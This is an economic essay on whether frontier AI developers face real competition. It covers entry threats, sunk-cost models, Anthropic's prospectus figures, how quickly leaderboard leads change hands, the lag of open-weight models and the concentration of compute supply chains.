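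Frontier AI fits the assumption of a slow incumbent even less well. A developer can change its prices in an afternoon, or give subscribers more use for the same money. Yet *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which covers 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, found that the price of using a given model fell by only about 10% a year. Adjusted for quality, prices fell by about 52% a year, mostly because new models were better rather than because old ones got cheaper. The 52% is uncertain because the rate changes a lot when benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data are left out. Developers evidently compete mainly by releasing new models, but that doesn't mean they couldn't cut the prices of old ones if a newcomer threatened their sales.

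A newcomer could protect itself by signing up customers before training its model. If the leader charged $5 and the newcomer persuaded buyers of all 10 billion units to commit to $3.50 for a year, the leader could not win back that year's sales by cutting its price later. The big cloud companies and software firms are large enough to arrange such deals. But they would have to commit to a model that did not yet exist, and the leader could offer them long contracts of its own.

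Customers' willingness to switch matters almost as much as the leader's reaction. If a newcomer attracts only 30% of the market during the year, its training cost is $3.33 a unit instead of $1, and it has to charge $5.33 to break even. A programmer who chooses a model from a menu can switch in seconds, but many of the leader's most valuable customers are likely to be businesses that have built its model into their work and would take longer to switch.

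The companies best placed to enter already own data centres, just as Southwest already operated at both airports. They cannot recover the chip time used by a failed training run, but they can start sooner and return the chips to other work if they leave. In the example, cutting the newcomer's delay from nine months to six would lower the price it needs from $6 to $4.

Few such companies exist, and several are poor candidates for surprise entry. Google, Meta and SpaceX already train large models, so they are existing rivals whose effect on prices is already visible. Amazon sells computing capacity to Anthropic and would be competing with its own customer. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) imagines a future in which AI output is as interchangeable as crude oil, but only companies on the scale of Exxon can afford to produce it. The threat of entry would then come from a few very large companies,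 each with its own reasons not to challenge the leader.

Companies with wealth and data centres have also failed to dislodge a leader before. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, note that Google still dominated internet search in 2024 despite the billions Microsoft had invested in Bing. They also worry that the technology giants could extend their power from one layer of the AI industry to another. A credible threat of entry by Amazon or Microsoft might hold down a leading developer's prices, but if either entered the market, the same company would own both models and cloud computing.

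### Measuring a threat

Market share cannot show whether the threat of entry is restraining a leader. When products change every few months, this year's share may also be a poor predictor of next year's, as Schrepel and Auer (2026) point out in *Special Issue*.

Falling prices can also be misleading evidence of competition. The consultancy RBB Economics prepared *Generative AI* (2026) for CCIA, a trade association of technology companies. The report cites plunging prices, and leaders repeatedly losing their place to rivals, as evidence consistent with effective competition. But if a developer's average cost falls from $3 to $1.50 and its price from $6 to $3, customers still pay twice the cost. Zhu also found that the price per completed task had stopped falling, because newer models generate more text while reasoning. A customer with a fixed list of tasks may therefore have seen no recent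 saving.

*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes a dashboard of six indices for measuring competition, instead of a single number. The indices cover market power, entry and scaling, innovation, market mobility, switching, and access to strategic inputs, and the weight on each varies between technologies and over time. Aoki, who is at the Japan Fair Trade Commission and Hitotsubashi University, developed the dashboard mainly with AI in mind.

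Keeping mobility separate from entry is particularly useful for frontier AI. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took turns in first place for five years and no fourth company came close, mobility would be high but there would be no entry. Those three would be restraining one another, and that restraint could end quickly if two of them merged or one withdrew. The switching index would help explain why Anthropic's sales kept growing in the third quarter of 2026 despite its users' complaints. The market power index would be the hardest to calculate, because it requires an estimate of cost, and developers do not publish what it costs to serve one more customer.

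The flexible weights are also a weakness, because two officials could use the same data and disagree. One who gives most weight to innovation could find the market healthy, while another who gives most weight to access to chips could find it nearly closed. Goolsbee and Syverson's method could provide a check that doesn't depend on weights. When a company with large data centres announces that it will train a frontier model, economists could compare the leader's prices and usage limits before the announcement with those between the announcement and the model's release. They would need to do this separately for the products the newcomer plans to compete with and for the leader's other products. If the leader improves its terms only on the threatened products, the threat of entry is restraining it, at least while the newcomer seems likely to enter.

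## Do sunk costs protect the leaders?

Hit-and-run entry only works if a newcomer can leave without losing much. Some of what frontier developers spend would be far easier to recover than the rest.

### What a developer could recover by leaving

Spending on chips is the easiest to recover, because other companies can use them and supply is short. Anthropic says its short-term compute "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A company with spare chips could probably rent them out at a profit. That would change if supply caught up with demand, and each new generation of chips makes older ones less attractive.

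Buildings and power connections last longer than chips but cannot be moved, so their resale value depends on someone else wanting a data centre in the same place. They also cost less. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, puts chips and other equipment at around 80% of a data centre's cost.

Renting capacity can also commit a developer to costs it can't escape. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, but by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*. Some of its power deals run for 20 years, compared with five for its chip leases. Tully finds that 70% of the $630 billion in seven of its infrastructure contracts is non-cancellable. If Anthropic stopped competing, it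 would still owe about $441 billion on those contracts, though it might recover some of that by letting others use the capacity.

A training run uses up electricity and chip time that nobody can resell. Only the model remains, and its value falls quickly. Nobody would pay more for old weights than it would cost to train an equally good model, and Goldstein and Salib say that this cost has been halving every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion to train would be worth at most $500 million after eight months and $125 million after two years. Zhu's finding that quality-adjusted prices fall by about 52% a year implies a slightly slower decline. An equally good open-weight model would immediately reduce the value of the weights to almost zero.

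Failed experiments leave even less behind, mainly the knowledge of what does not work. Researchers hold most of that knowledge and can take it to another employer, and their past salaries are also sunk. In 2024, large technology companies hired the teams of smaller developers in takeover-like deals, which suggests that investors can sometimes recover part of this money by finding a buyer for the staff and the technology together.

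Sunk spending on research and training is therefore a real risk for a newcomer. How many developers can survive that risk depends on whether the amount they must spend is fixed or they keep raising it.

### If the cost of entry were fixed

The economist John Sutton distinguished between exogenous and endogenous sunk costs. Technology sets an exogenous sunk cost, such as the price of the smallest efficient factory. Firms choose an endogenous one, such as a research or advertising budget, to outdo one another.

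The exogenous case is easiest to see in the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to sell and the price adjusts until buyers take everything. Suppose *N* identical firms share a market in which buyers spend a total of *S* whatever the price. If one firm raises its output by 1%, total output rises by 1/*N* per cent and the price falls by the same percentage. The firm stops expanding when the extra revenue just covers the extra running costs, which happens when its margin over those costs is 1/*N* of the price. Each firm takes *S*/*N* in revenue, so its profit before the cost of entry is *S*/*N*².

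New firms enter until each firm's profit, *S*/*N*², just covers the cost of entry, *F*. The number of firms, *N*, is then the square root of *S*/*F*, where *S* is the size of the market. A $100 billion market with a $1 billion entry cost has room for 10 firms. If the market grows to $400 billion, it has room for 20.

The result depends on fairly gentle price competition. In a Bertrand-style price war, only one developer can survive, however large the market is. The Cournot model fits better when developers have to order compute long before they use it, because none can then serve the whole market at short notice.

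### When developers choose how much to sink

Now suppose that firms also compete on quality and that buyers choose whichever product gives them the most quality per dollar. A firm with quality *u*, facing *N* − 1 rivals with quality *v*, then earns this much before paying for research:

*S* × [1 − 1/(1/(*N* − 1) + *u*/*v*)]²

If all firms have the same quality, this is again *S*/*N*². If one firm improves its quality by 1% and the others don't, its profit before research costs rises by 2(*N* − 1)²/*N* per cent, which is 1% with two firms and 4.5% with four. A small quality lead therefore raises a firm's profit by a larger percentage when it has more rivals.

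Better quality costs money. Let *g* be the elasticity of cost with respect to quality, meaning that a 1% improvement raises the research bill by *g* per cent. Free entry pushes each firm's profit down until it equals its research bill. The two percentages apply to the same sum of money, so a firm has no reason to change its spending only when they are equal:

2(*N* − 1)²/*N* = *g*, or *N* + 1/*N* − 2 = *g*/2

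Here, the size of the market doesn't affect how many firms it can support. If the market quadruples, each firm's profit before research spending quadruples, but each firm also spends four times as much on research, so there is still no room for a new one.

| *g* | Cost of doubling quality | *N* | Whole firms that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as much | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 times as much | about 2.6 | 2 |
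| 4 | 16 times as much | about 3.7 | 3 |

The fractions matter because a market cannot hold 0.6 of a firm. With *g* = 2 and a $100 billion market, two firms would each make $25 billion before research, spend $12.5 billion on it and keep the other $12.5 billion. If a third firm entered, competition would raise each firm's research spending to $14.8 billion and cut its profit before research to $11.1 billion, so all three would lose money. The two existing firms can therefore earn large profits for years without attracting a competitor.

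Nobody has measured *g* for AI, because quality here means what buyers are willing to pay for rather than a benchmark score. If it took ten times the spending to double what buyers would pay, *g* would be about 3.3 and *N* about 3.4. For the market to have room for ten firms, *g* would have to be about 16, which means doubling quality would take about 75,000 times the spending. So if research spending bought less quality, the market would become less concentrated, because outspending a rival would achieve less. If AI systems made research far more productive, *g* could fall below 1, and two equal firms could no longer both break even.

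Sutton tested the distinction in *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991) on 20 food and drink industries in six countries. Larger markets tended to be less concentrated where firms advertised little, but even very large markets stayed concentrated where firms advertised heavily, as makers of breakfast cereal do. His later work qualifies this for research spending. An industry can spend heavily on research and still have many firms if customers want different technologies, because a firm that outspends everyone on one technology wins few customers from the others. General-purpose models weaken this protection against concentration, because a better base model tends to improve a developer's products for programmers, lawyers and scientists all at once.

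The theory predicts a lasting oligopoly, a market with a few sellers, but it does not predict who they will be. It assumes that every firm faces the same costs and chooses its spending afresh. The current leader cannot recover what it spent on its last model, and it has to outspend its rivals again to lead with the next one. High research costs therefore protect the leading developers from outsiders but not from each other. A permanent leader needs some further advantage that carries over from one generation of models to the next.

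### The theory and Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to IANS's *AI firm Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO, reports $16.3 billion half-year revenue* (2026). It reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to the amended prospectus cited in Nolan's *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). One company's sales are a crude measure of a market, but if the whole market had grown a hundredfold and entry costs had stayed fixed, there would be room for ten times as many developers.

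Something like that did happen for any fixed level of capability, since 16 developers had overtaken the original GPT-4 by late 2024. The group at the frontier hasn't grown in the same way, and its costs have risen instead. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, write that staying at the frontier becomes two to three and a half times as expensive every year. If the cost of reaching a given level also halves every eight months, the leaders are buying the equivalent of roughly six to ten times as much training every year. Sutton's theory predicts that firms will behave this way when they choose their own sunk costs.

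*Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent $2.4 billion directly on serving customers and $9.7 billion, about 60% of revenue, on research. Kahn describes the $9.7 billion as computing and infrastructure, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives a lower total for all the company's compute, so the research figure probably includes salaries and other costs too. Accounting categories don't exactly match economists' division between fixed and variable costs, but research spending four times the cost of serving customers suggests that the fixed costs of staying at the frontier are large.

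The accounts fit the simple model less well on prices. With three equal firms, the margin over running costs should be a third of the price. Anthropic's margin over direct costs in that half-year was about 85% of revenue. Some of the cost of serving users may appear under other headings, and scarce compute keeps prices up. But a margin this large also suggests that customers do not treat Claude as interchangeable with its rivals. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue growth between the second and third quarters by about $600 million, which shows some pressure on prices but nothing close to a price war.

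The cost of repeating Anthropic's rise shows the escalation most clearly. Mowshowitz calculates from the October filing that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. It had used only about $10 billion of its investors' money since its founding in 2021, because customers paid for much of the rest of its spending. A newcomer with no customers would use up the same amount in about six months if it matched Anthropic's research budget. It might spend less by copying methods that the leaders had to discover, but it would then be following them rather than competing for first place.

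### Capacity as a warning to newcomers

Spending on data centres can deter rivals in another way. In 1980 the economist Avinash Dixit showed that a firm can keep others out by buying capacity before they decide whether to enter, provided it cannot easily get the money back.

Suppose the price of AI, in dollars, is 13 minus the number of units sold, in billions. Capacity costs $3 a unit and running it costs another $1. A newcomer must also spend $6 billion on training. If the leader and the newcomer both buy capacity only as they need it, each sells 3 billion units at $7 and makes $9 billion before training costs. The newcomer enters because it still makes $3 billion after paying for training.

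Now suppose the leader has already paid for enough capacity to supply 5 billion units. Each unit costs it only $1 more to produce, so it will sell all 5 billion even if a rival appears. The newcomer's most profitable choice is then to sell 2 billion units at $6, which earns it $4 billion. That is less than the cost of training, so it stays out. The leader sells its 5 billion units at $8 and makes $20 billion before its own training costs, only $250 million less than it would make if entry were impossible.

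The threat works because the cost of the capacity is sunk. If the leader could sell unused capacity for the $3 a unit it paid, using that capacity would cost it $4 a unit again. It would then cut its output to 3 billion units when the newcomer arrived, and the newcomer would know this in advance.

Anthropic owns few data centres, but its contracts look rather like Dixit's capacity. It must pay for much of the compute even if it goes unused, and potential rivals can read about the contracts in its prospectus. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes its total from the 10 November amendment. Of the $900.9 billion, $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030.

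But while compute is scarce, these contracts are only a weak threat to newcomers. If Anthropic lost customers to one, it could use the spare capacity for research or perhaps rent it out, so it would have less reason to flood the market with cheap answers. The threat would be much more credible in a glut, when nobody else wanted the chips.

Deterrence also doesn't seem to be the motive. Amodei said in December 2025 that too little capacity could send customers to competitors and too much could leave Anthropic unable to pay for it. He also said the company plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile. A company trying to deter newcomers would be more likely to build too much. In any case, OpenAI and Google know about the commitments, have already entered the market, and are building capacity of their own.

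The same contracts could bankrupt the company that signed them. Anthropic's payments average about $117 billion a year between October 2027 and the end of 2030, while its third-quarter revenue, annualized, is about $68 billion. Kahn notes that many of its customers can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Anthropic has tried to narrow this mismatch by offering discounts to businesses that commit to minimum spending over several years.

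### What a bust would do

If demand is lower than expected, the industry could end up with far more data centres than it can pay for. Whether that would help newcomers depends largely on who buys the data centres and how long they stay useful.

In *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that a bust like the American railroad busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. The railroads are a reasonable comparison for the scale of investment. Fortune (2026) counts three railroad construction booms and busts between 1869 and 1896, with spending peaking at nearly 5% of GDP in the early 1870s. Consolidation followed the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two-thirds of the country's track, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

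Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, prefers the comparison with the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s. Investors lost heavily on those networks, and Nandlall thinks an AI crash could similarly let utilities and infrastructure funds buy assets cheaply. These owners would rent out the assets rather than train models themselves. New developers would benefit only if they could rent on the same terms as the surviving giants.

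Cheap assets would also be less useful to a newcomer than they were after the earlier busts. Railroad track and optical fibre stay useful for decades, but around 80% of the money in a data centre goes on equipment that newer chips soon outclass, so a newcomer would have perhaps a few years to benefit from it. The surviving leaders could buy the cheap chips too, and if they still competed on quality, they would use them for larger training runs.

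Who did the buying would depend on who had cash. Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September, by Nolan's account. Its share sale in November raised more than $81.3 billion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026), although the prospectus had provided for existing shareholders to sell some of the shares and keep the proceeds. That would make Anthropic a strong buyer in a short slump. In a long one, its non-cancellable contracts could use up the cash, and a rival such as Google, with profits from other businesses, would be better placed to buy.

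Wheeler's warning about concentration is therefore more convincing than any forecast that today's leaders would gain from it. The railroads became more concentrated partly because financiers such as J.P. Morgan reorganised bankrupt lines, so the companies that built the track did not always keep control of it.

Open-weight models could spread some of the benefits more widely. Princeton CITP suggests they might be the "stranded assets" that support later innovation, as abandoned fibre once did. A company using free weights and cheap second-hand chips could sell a good service without paying for frontier research. That would put pressure on the prices of older models, but a company that wanted to build the best new model would still have to match the survivors' research budgets.

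## How quickly do leads disappear?

Heavy research spending has not kept any developer in first place for long. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had no clear equal for about a year, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. The lead has since changed much more often, and open-weight models have usually matched the leading models within months. Whether such short leads rule out lasting dominance depends on who is catching up and how much the leader can earn before they do.

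### Who has led since GPT-4

GPT-4's long lead was partly due to slow progress among the top models. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one capability score, gives the original GPT-4 126 points and OpenAI's flagship of November 2024 only 129, so the score rivals had to match barely rose. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that OpenAI built the models in between to be cheaper and faster, not smarter.

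OpenAI retook the lead on 12 September 2024 with o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Google and OpenAI then began alternating in first place. The table follows Epoch AI's scores from April 2025 and counts a developer's updates to its own leading model as part of the same lead.

| Model | Released | Score | Days until another developer overtook |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (OpenAI) | 16 April 2025 | 147.3 | 84 |
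| Grok 4 (xAI, now part of SpaceX) | 9 July 2025 | 147.4 | 29 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | 103 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI) | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | still ahead in May 2026 |

The six completed leads lasted 54 days on average. Some may not have been real, because the margins of error are about ten points wide and no new leader beat the last by more than four. A safer reading is that a few companies were roughly level for a year.

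Claude Fable 5 set a new high on a different index on 9 June 2026, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), though Anthropic temporarily switched the model off that month. In October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in joint first place with 169 points. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was three points behind, the closest Google had come since February. Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174 by 11 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*), and Raschka still ranked it first on 3 December.

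A company can also gain a great deal without leading these rankings. Cloutier and colleagues note that Anthropic did not compete for the top of the reasoning leaderboards in 2024 and 2025, while it was turning Claude into the default tool for programmers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below GPT-5.2 on their own tests, but they still date the era of AI agents from Opus 4.5 because users found it more reliable and Anthropic had built better software around it. Anthropic's annualised revenue grew by more than $65 billion between May 2025, when its coding tool Claude Code became generally available, and August 2026.

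The record is strong evidence that no single developer is dominant today, but weaker evidence that newcomers can take the lead. Apart from xAI's four weeks in 2025, the lead has moved among the same three companies, all of which were already training large models when GPT-4 came out.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

Most of the companies closest behind those three release open-weight models. Raschka measures their lag by counting back from the day a model's weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as high on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on 4 November 2026 with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo,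 was 177 days behind. Earlier open-weight models were between 71 days (Meta's Llama 3.1) and 130 days (DeepSeek-R1) behind when they were released.

This method cannot show how long the current leader will stay ahead. Fable 5.2 scored 368, 31 points more than Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo is only 14 points, and the closed frontier took 84 days to cross it.

Other measures of general capability give similar lags. Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months between January and May 2026, up from three in its earlier estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

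Open-weight models are further behind in cybersecurity. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares open-weight and closed models on a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only security tests. In October the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (157, released in March) and GPT-5.5 (162, released in April). The best closed models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2, down from six to ten months for previous open-weight models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged the same model "significantly less capable than the strongest closed U.S. models".

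Models that are only months behind can still be much less capable. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July 2026. In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 finished all 32 steps in one attempt out of ten, while the strongest closed models did so in six or seven. In another test, the models had to exploit 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best closed models gained full control in 20 cases on average and Kimi K3 in none. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not have got the same results from them.

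The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek caught up with o1-preview in 130 days. On Cloutier and colleagues' tests, the first DeepSeek-R1 was still 12 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview's release. *How far behind are open models?* covers 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on tasks that closely resemble a public test, which raises the score more than it improves the model. Cloutier and colleagues found that Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on their tests, yet they preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

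They also argue that open-weight developers have taken half as long to catch up in each new era of AI, most recently 4.8 months to match Opus 4.5. The trend is fragile because it rests on only three eras, and the latest figure would be six months if measured from GPT-5.2 instead of Opus 4.5. Dborin's post *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extrapolates one such trend to the date in its title, although Dborin also found a steady gap of about five months across 18 benchmarks. By Raschka's count, the lag on that date was 93 days.

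### Shares of use and shares of money

Customers have moved quickly to open-weight models, at least where they can easily compare prices. OpenRouter is a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models through one connection. According to its *State of AI 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of OpenRouter's tokens (the words and word fragments that models read and write) in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in late November 2026. Closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the spending, which implies that customers paid roughly ten times as much per token for them.

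On a similar service run by Vercel, the open-weight share of tokens rose from 11% in April 2026 to 62% in late August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. But Mozilla estimates that open models account for 20% of tokens and 4% of revenue in a broader market, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Services like OpenRouter attract the customers most willing to switch, and their data excludes what businesses buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI.

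*Market Share Analysis for Closed-Weight and Open-Weight AI Models* (Thomas, 2026) examines four possible measures of market share: turnover, tokens, downloads and web traffic. Data that cover the whole market in comparable units are hard to find because people use models in so many ways. Turnover misses a bank that runs free weights on its own computers. Download counts don't show how many people use a model, which could be a million or none. Web traffic leaves out programs that call a model directly.

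Token counts exaggerate the importance of agents because agents reread their earlier work at every step. On OpenRouter, the average agent request in October carried 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from a person. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise". One reason is that the large cloud companies don't seem to publish separate figures for open and closed models.

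Thomas concludes that where nobody can measure market shares properly, competition authorities have to look directly at how competition works. This would be a significant change from starting with a share of sales. Thomas also concludes that the authorities need more research, especially surveys.

Revenue figures at least show that OpenAI and Microsoft did not keep the large share of spending they had in 2023. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $25 billion in March 2026 while Anthropic narrowed the gap, according to a news report that Goldstein and Salib cite. By August, Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $65 billion.

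Open-weight models can also weaken a leader without taking much of its revenue. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that these models don't need to win market share to set the price. Tunguz (2026) notes in *A Change in AI Strategy* that OpenAI cut the price of its Luna model by more than 80% to win share. Still, the closed developers' share of spending matters because that money pays for the next generation of models.

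### Why last season's capability gets cheap

Goldstein and Salib, who expect rivals to keep catching up cheaply within months, call this fast-following and give two reasons for it. The first is that the benefits of extra compute follow a power law. In the usual form, a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text, is

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−*α*)

where *C* is the training compute and *a* and *α* are constants. Early research on language models put *α* at about 0.05. Ten times the compute then reduces the loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. A follower that spends a tenth as much as the leader can therefore build a model that predicts text nearly as well.

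Power laws make a follower's model cheap, but customers may not accept it as a substitute for the leader's. They pay for finished work, and a small difference in loss can decide whether a model finishes a job at all.

Their second reason is that training costs halve every eight months as better methods reduce the compute needed. Matching a $1 billion training run *t* months later therefore costs $1 billion × 2^(−*t*/8), which is $771 million after three months and $595 million after six. A company that couldn't afford the original run probably couldn't afford to match it six months later either.

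Yet followers have spent far less than the halving rule predicts. GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train, so under the rule, matching it 21 months later should have cost about $16 million. DeepSeek's V3, released at that point, was considerably better than GPT-4 and cost just over $5 million. Critics object that the $5 million excludes the research behind the model. Goldstein and Salib reply that the GPT-4 figure excludes research too, and that anyone can now repeat DeepSeek's training run without repeating the research.

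Epoch AI gives a score of 142 to both Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and the updated DeepSeek-R1, released 93 days later. It estimates that Anthropic used 3.3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train its model and that DeepSeek used 4.0 × 10²⁴, about an eighth as many. The halving rule would have reduced the requirement by less than a quarter over 93 days, so it explains only part of the difference. Errors in the estimates, or qualities of Claude that the score does not capture, may explain some of the rest.

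### What followers get from the leader

Distillation is probably the most controversial of these sources. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability. In the original form of distillation, a weaker model (the student) learns to reproduce the probabilities of a stronger one (the teacher). A web page might complete "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra", while a teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and Melbourne 2%, so the student also learns which mistakes are plausible. Training adjusts the student to minimise −Σ *p* log *q*, where *p* is the teacher's probability for each token and *q* is the student's. This quantity is smallest when the two sets of probabilities are identical.

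Sellers of closed models rarely reveal all these probabilities, so a rival usually collects written answers. It sends the teacher many prompts, discards answers that fail a check, such as code that does not run, and trains the student on the rest. This can replace much expensive trial and error. In reinforcement learning, the method behind today's reasoning models, a model attempts hard problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to the rare successes. A student that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts needs about 1,000 attempts to produce one good solution, while a teacher that solves it half the time needs about two.

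A model trained to imitate a rival model's answers learns most about the kinds of problem its own developer thought to ask about, and imitation alone gives it no way to surpass the rival. Developers can also hide their models' reasoning and block accounts that seem to be collecting answers, and governments may restrict this kind of training.

Published research helps even rivals that never query the leader's model. Google invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and published it in 2017. Goldstein and Salib point out that OpenAI and Anthropic then overtook Google, even though it had plenty of money and computing power and had looked like the obvious future monopolist. Cloutier and colleagues recall that OpenAI's earlier papers and hiring had pointed towards reasoning models such as o1, and that every major developer was publishing related research by mid-2024.

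Followers also save money by knowing what works. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion trying ten ideas at $100 million each, and one succeeds. A rival that can tell which idea succeeded spends only $100 million, even if it has to work out the details itself. Often the released product is enough of a hint. Customers could see, for example, that o1-preview spent time reasoning before it answered.

Cheaper chips should matter least over a few months. If the price of compute fell by 30% a year, waiting six months would lower the $595 million bill to about $498 million. In 2026 the chip shortage made even that saving doubtful.

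Nobody has measured how much each of these sources contributes, which matters because a leader can limit only some of them. It can stop publishing its research and make distillation harder, but it can't sell a product without revealing that it works.

### What a few months are worth

A short lead may still be very profitable. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A task that costs $13 when a model can first do it would cost about $5.50 after four months and $1 after a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell much faster, from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. These figures track the cheapest way to reach a fixed score, which is probably one reason they fall so much faster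 than the posted prices in Zhu's study. They suggest that a leader has to earn most of its money from a new capability early.

Suppose a model makes $1 billion a month until a rival matches it and $100 million a month afterwards. If rivals take four months to match it, the model makes $4.8 billion in its first year, 83% of it in the first four months. If the leader releases a better model every four months, it makes $12 billion a year. Rivals match each model after four months, but they never catch up because the leader has released a better one by then.

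Fast followers alone do not rule out lasting dominance, because they would hold down only the price of older capabilities. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have so far prevented it by repeatedly overtaking one another. Open-weight developers provide weaker protection. If a leader stopped improving, they would erase most of its advantage within months.

That protection may depend on the leader selling access to its best model. If followers rely heavily on distillation, they can catch up with a model only when the leader sells access to it. A leader could slow them down by withholding its best model, but it would lose the revenue from selling it and give other closed developers a chance to win its customers.

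Developers already have stronger models than the public can use, if only because they test them before release. Cloutier and colleagues report that 218 days passed between the end of GPT-4's training and its release. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos, the model behind Claude Fable 5, in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's Ergo matched Fable 5 another 175 days later, so Anthropic would have had a model of that standard about 289 days before Amazon's was available to download. Amazon presumably tested Ergo before releasing it too, so the gap between the two companies' private models was probably smaller. The lags that Raschka and Epoch AI measure are a poor guide to how far ahead a developer is in private, and a private lead matters most if the developer can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

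## Can control of compute shut rivals out?

A rival that knows how to match the leader's model still needs chips to train its own, and more chips to serve customers. A leader could therefore protect itself by buying up the compute rivals need. A chip or cloud company that also builds models could do the same by refusing to supply rival developers.

### From lithography to power

The supply chain begins with machines that print circuit patterns onto silicon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use it. Factories called foundries use these machines to make chips that other companies design. AI chips, or accelerators, also need stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside the processor, because a fast processor sits idle when data reaches it slowly.

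| Stage | Main suppliers | Rough time to expand |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | A year or more per machine, longer to raise ASML's own output |
| Foundries for advanced chips | TSMC, with Samsung and Intel well behind | Two to four years for a factory |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Two to three years for a factory |
| Accelerators | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | Two to three years for a new design |
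| Data centres and cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle, SpaceX and many specialists | Six months to two years |
| Electricity | Many power companies, but only three main makers of large gas turbines | Months for small on-site generators, often several years for a grid connection |

The lower stages have the fewest suppliers and are among the slowest to expand. TSMC began building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and started volume production at the end of 2024. Data centres can grow much faster. Epoch AI estimates that SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Tennessee grew from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025.

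Nvidia's challengers now sell on a large scale. Anthropic alone has arranged for several gigawatts each of Amazon's and Google's own chips, and Forkast reports another two gigawatts from AMD. Huawei is much further behind. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that it produces about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

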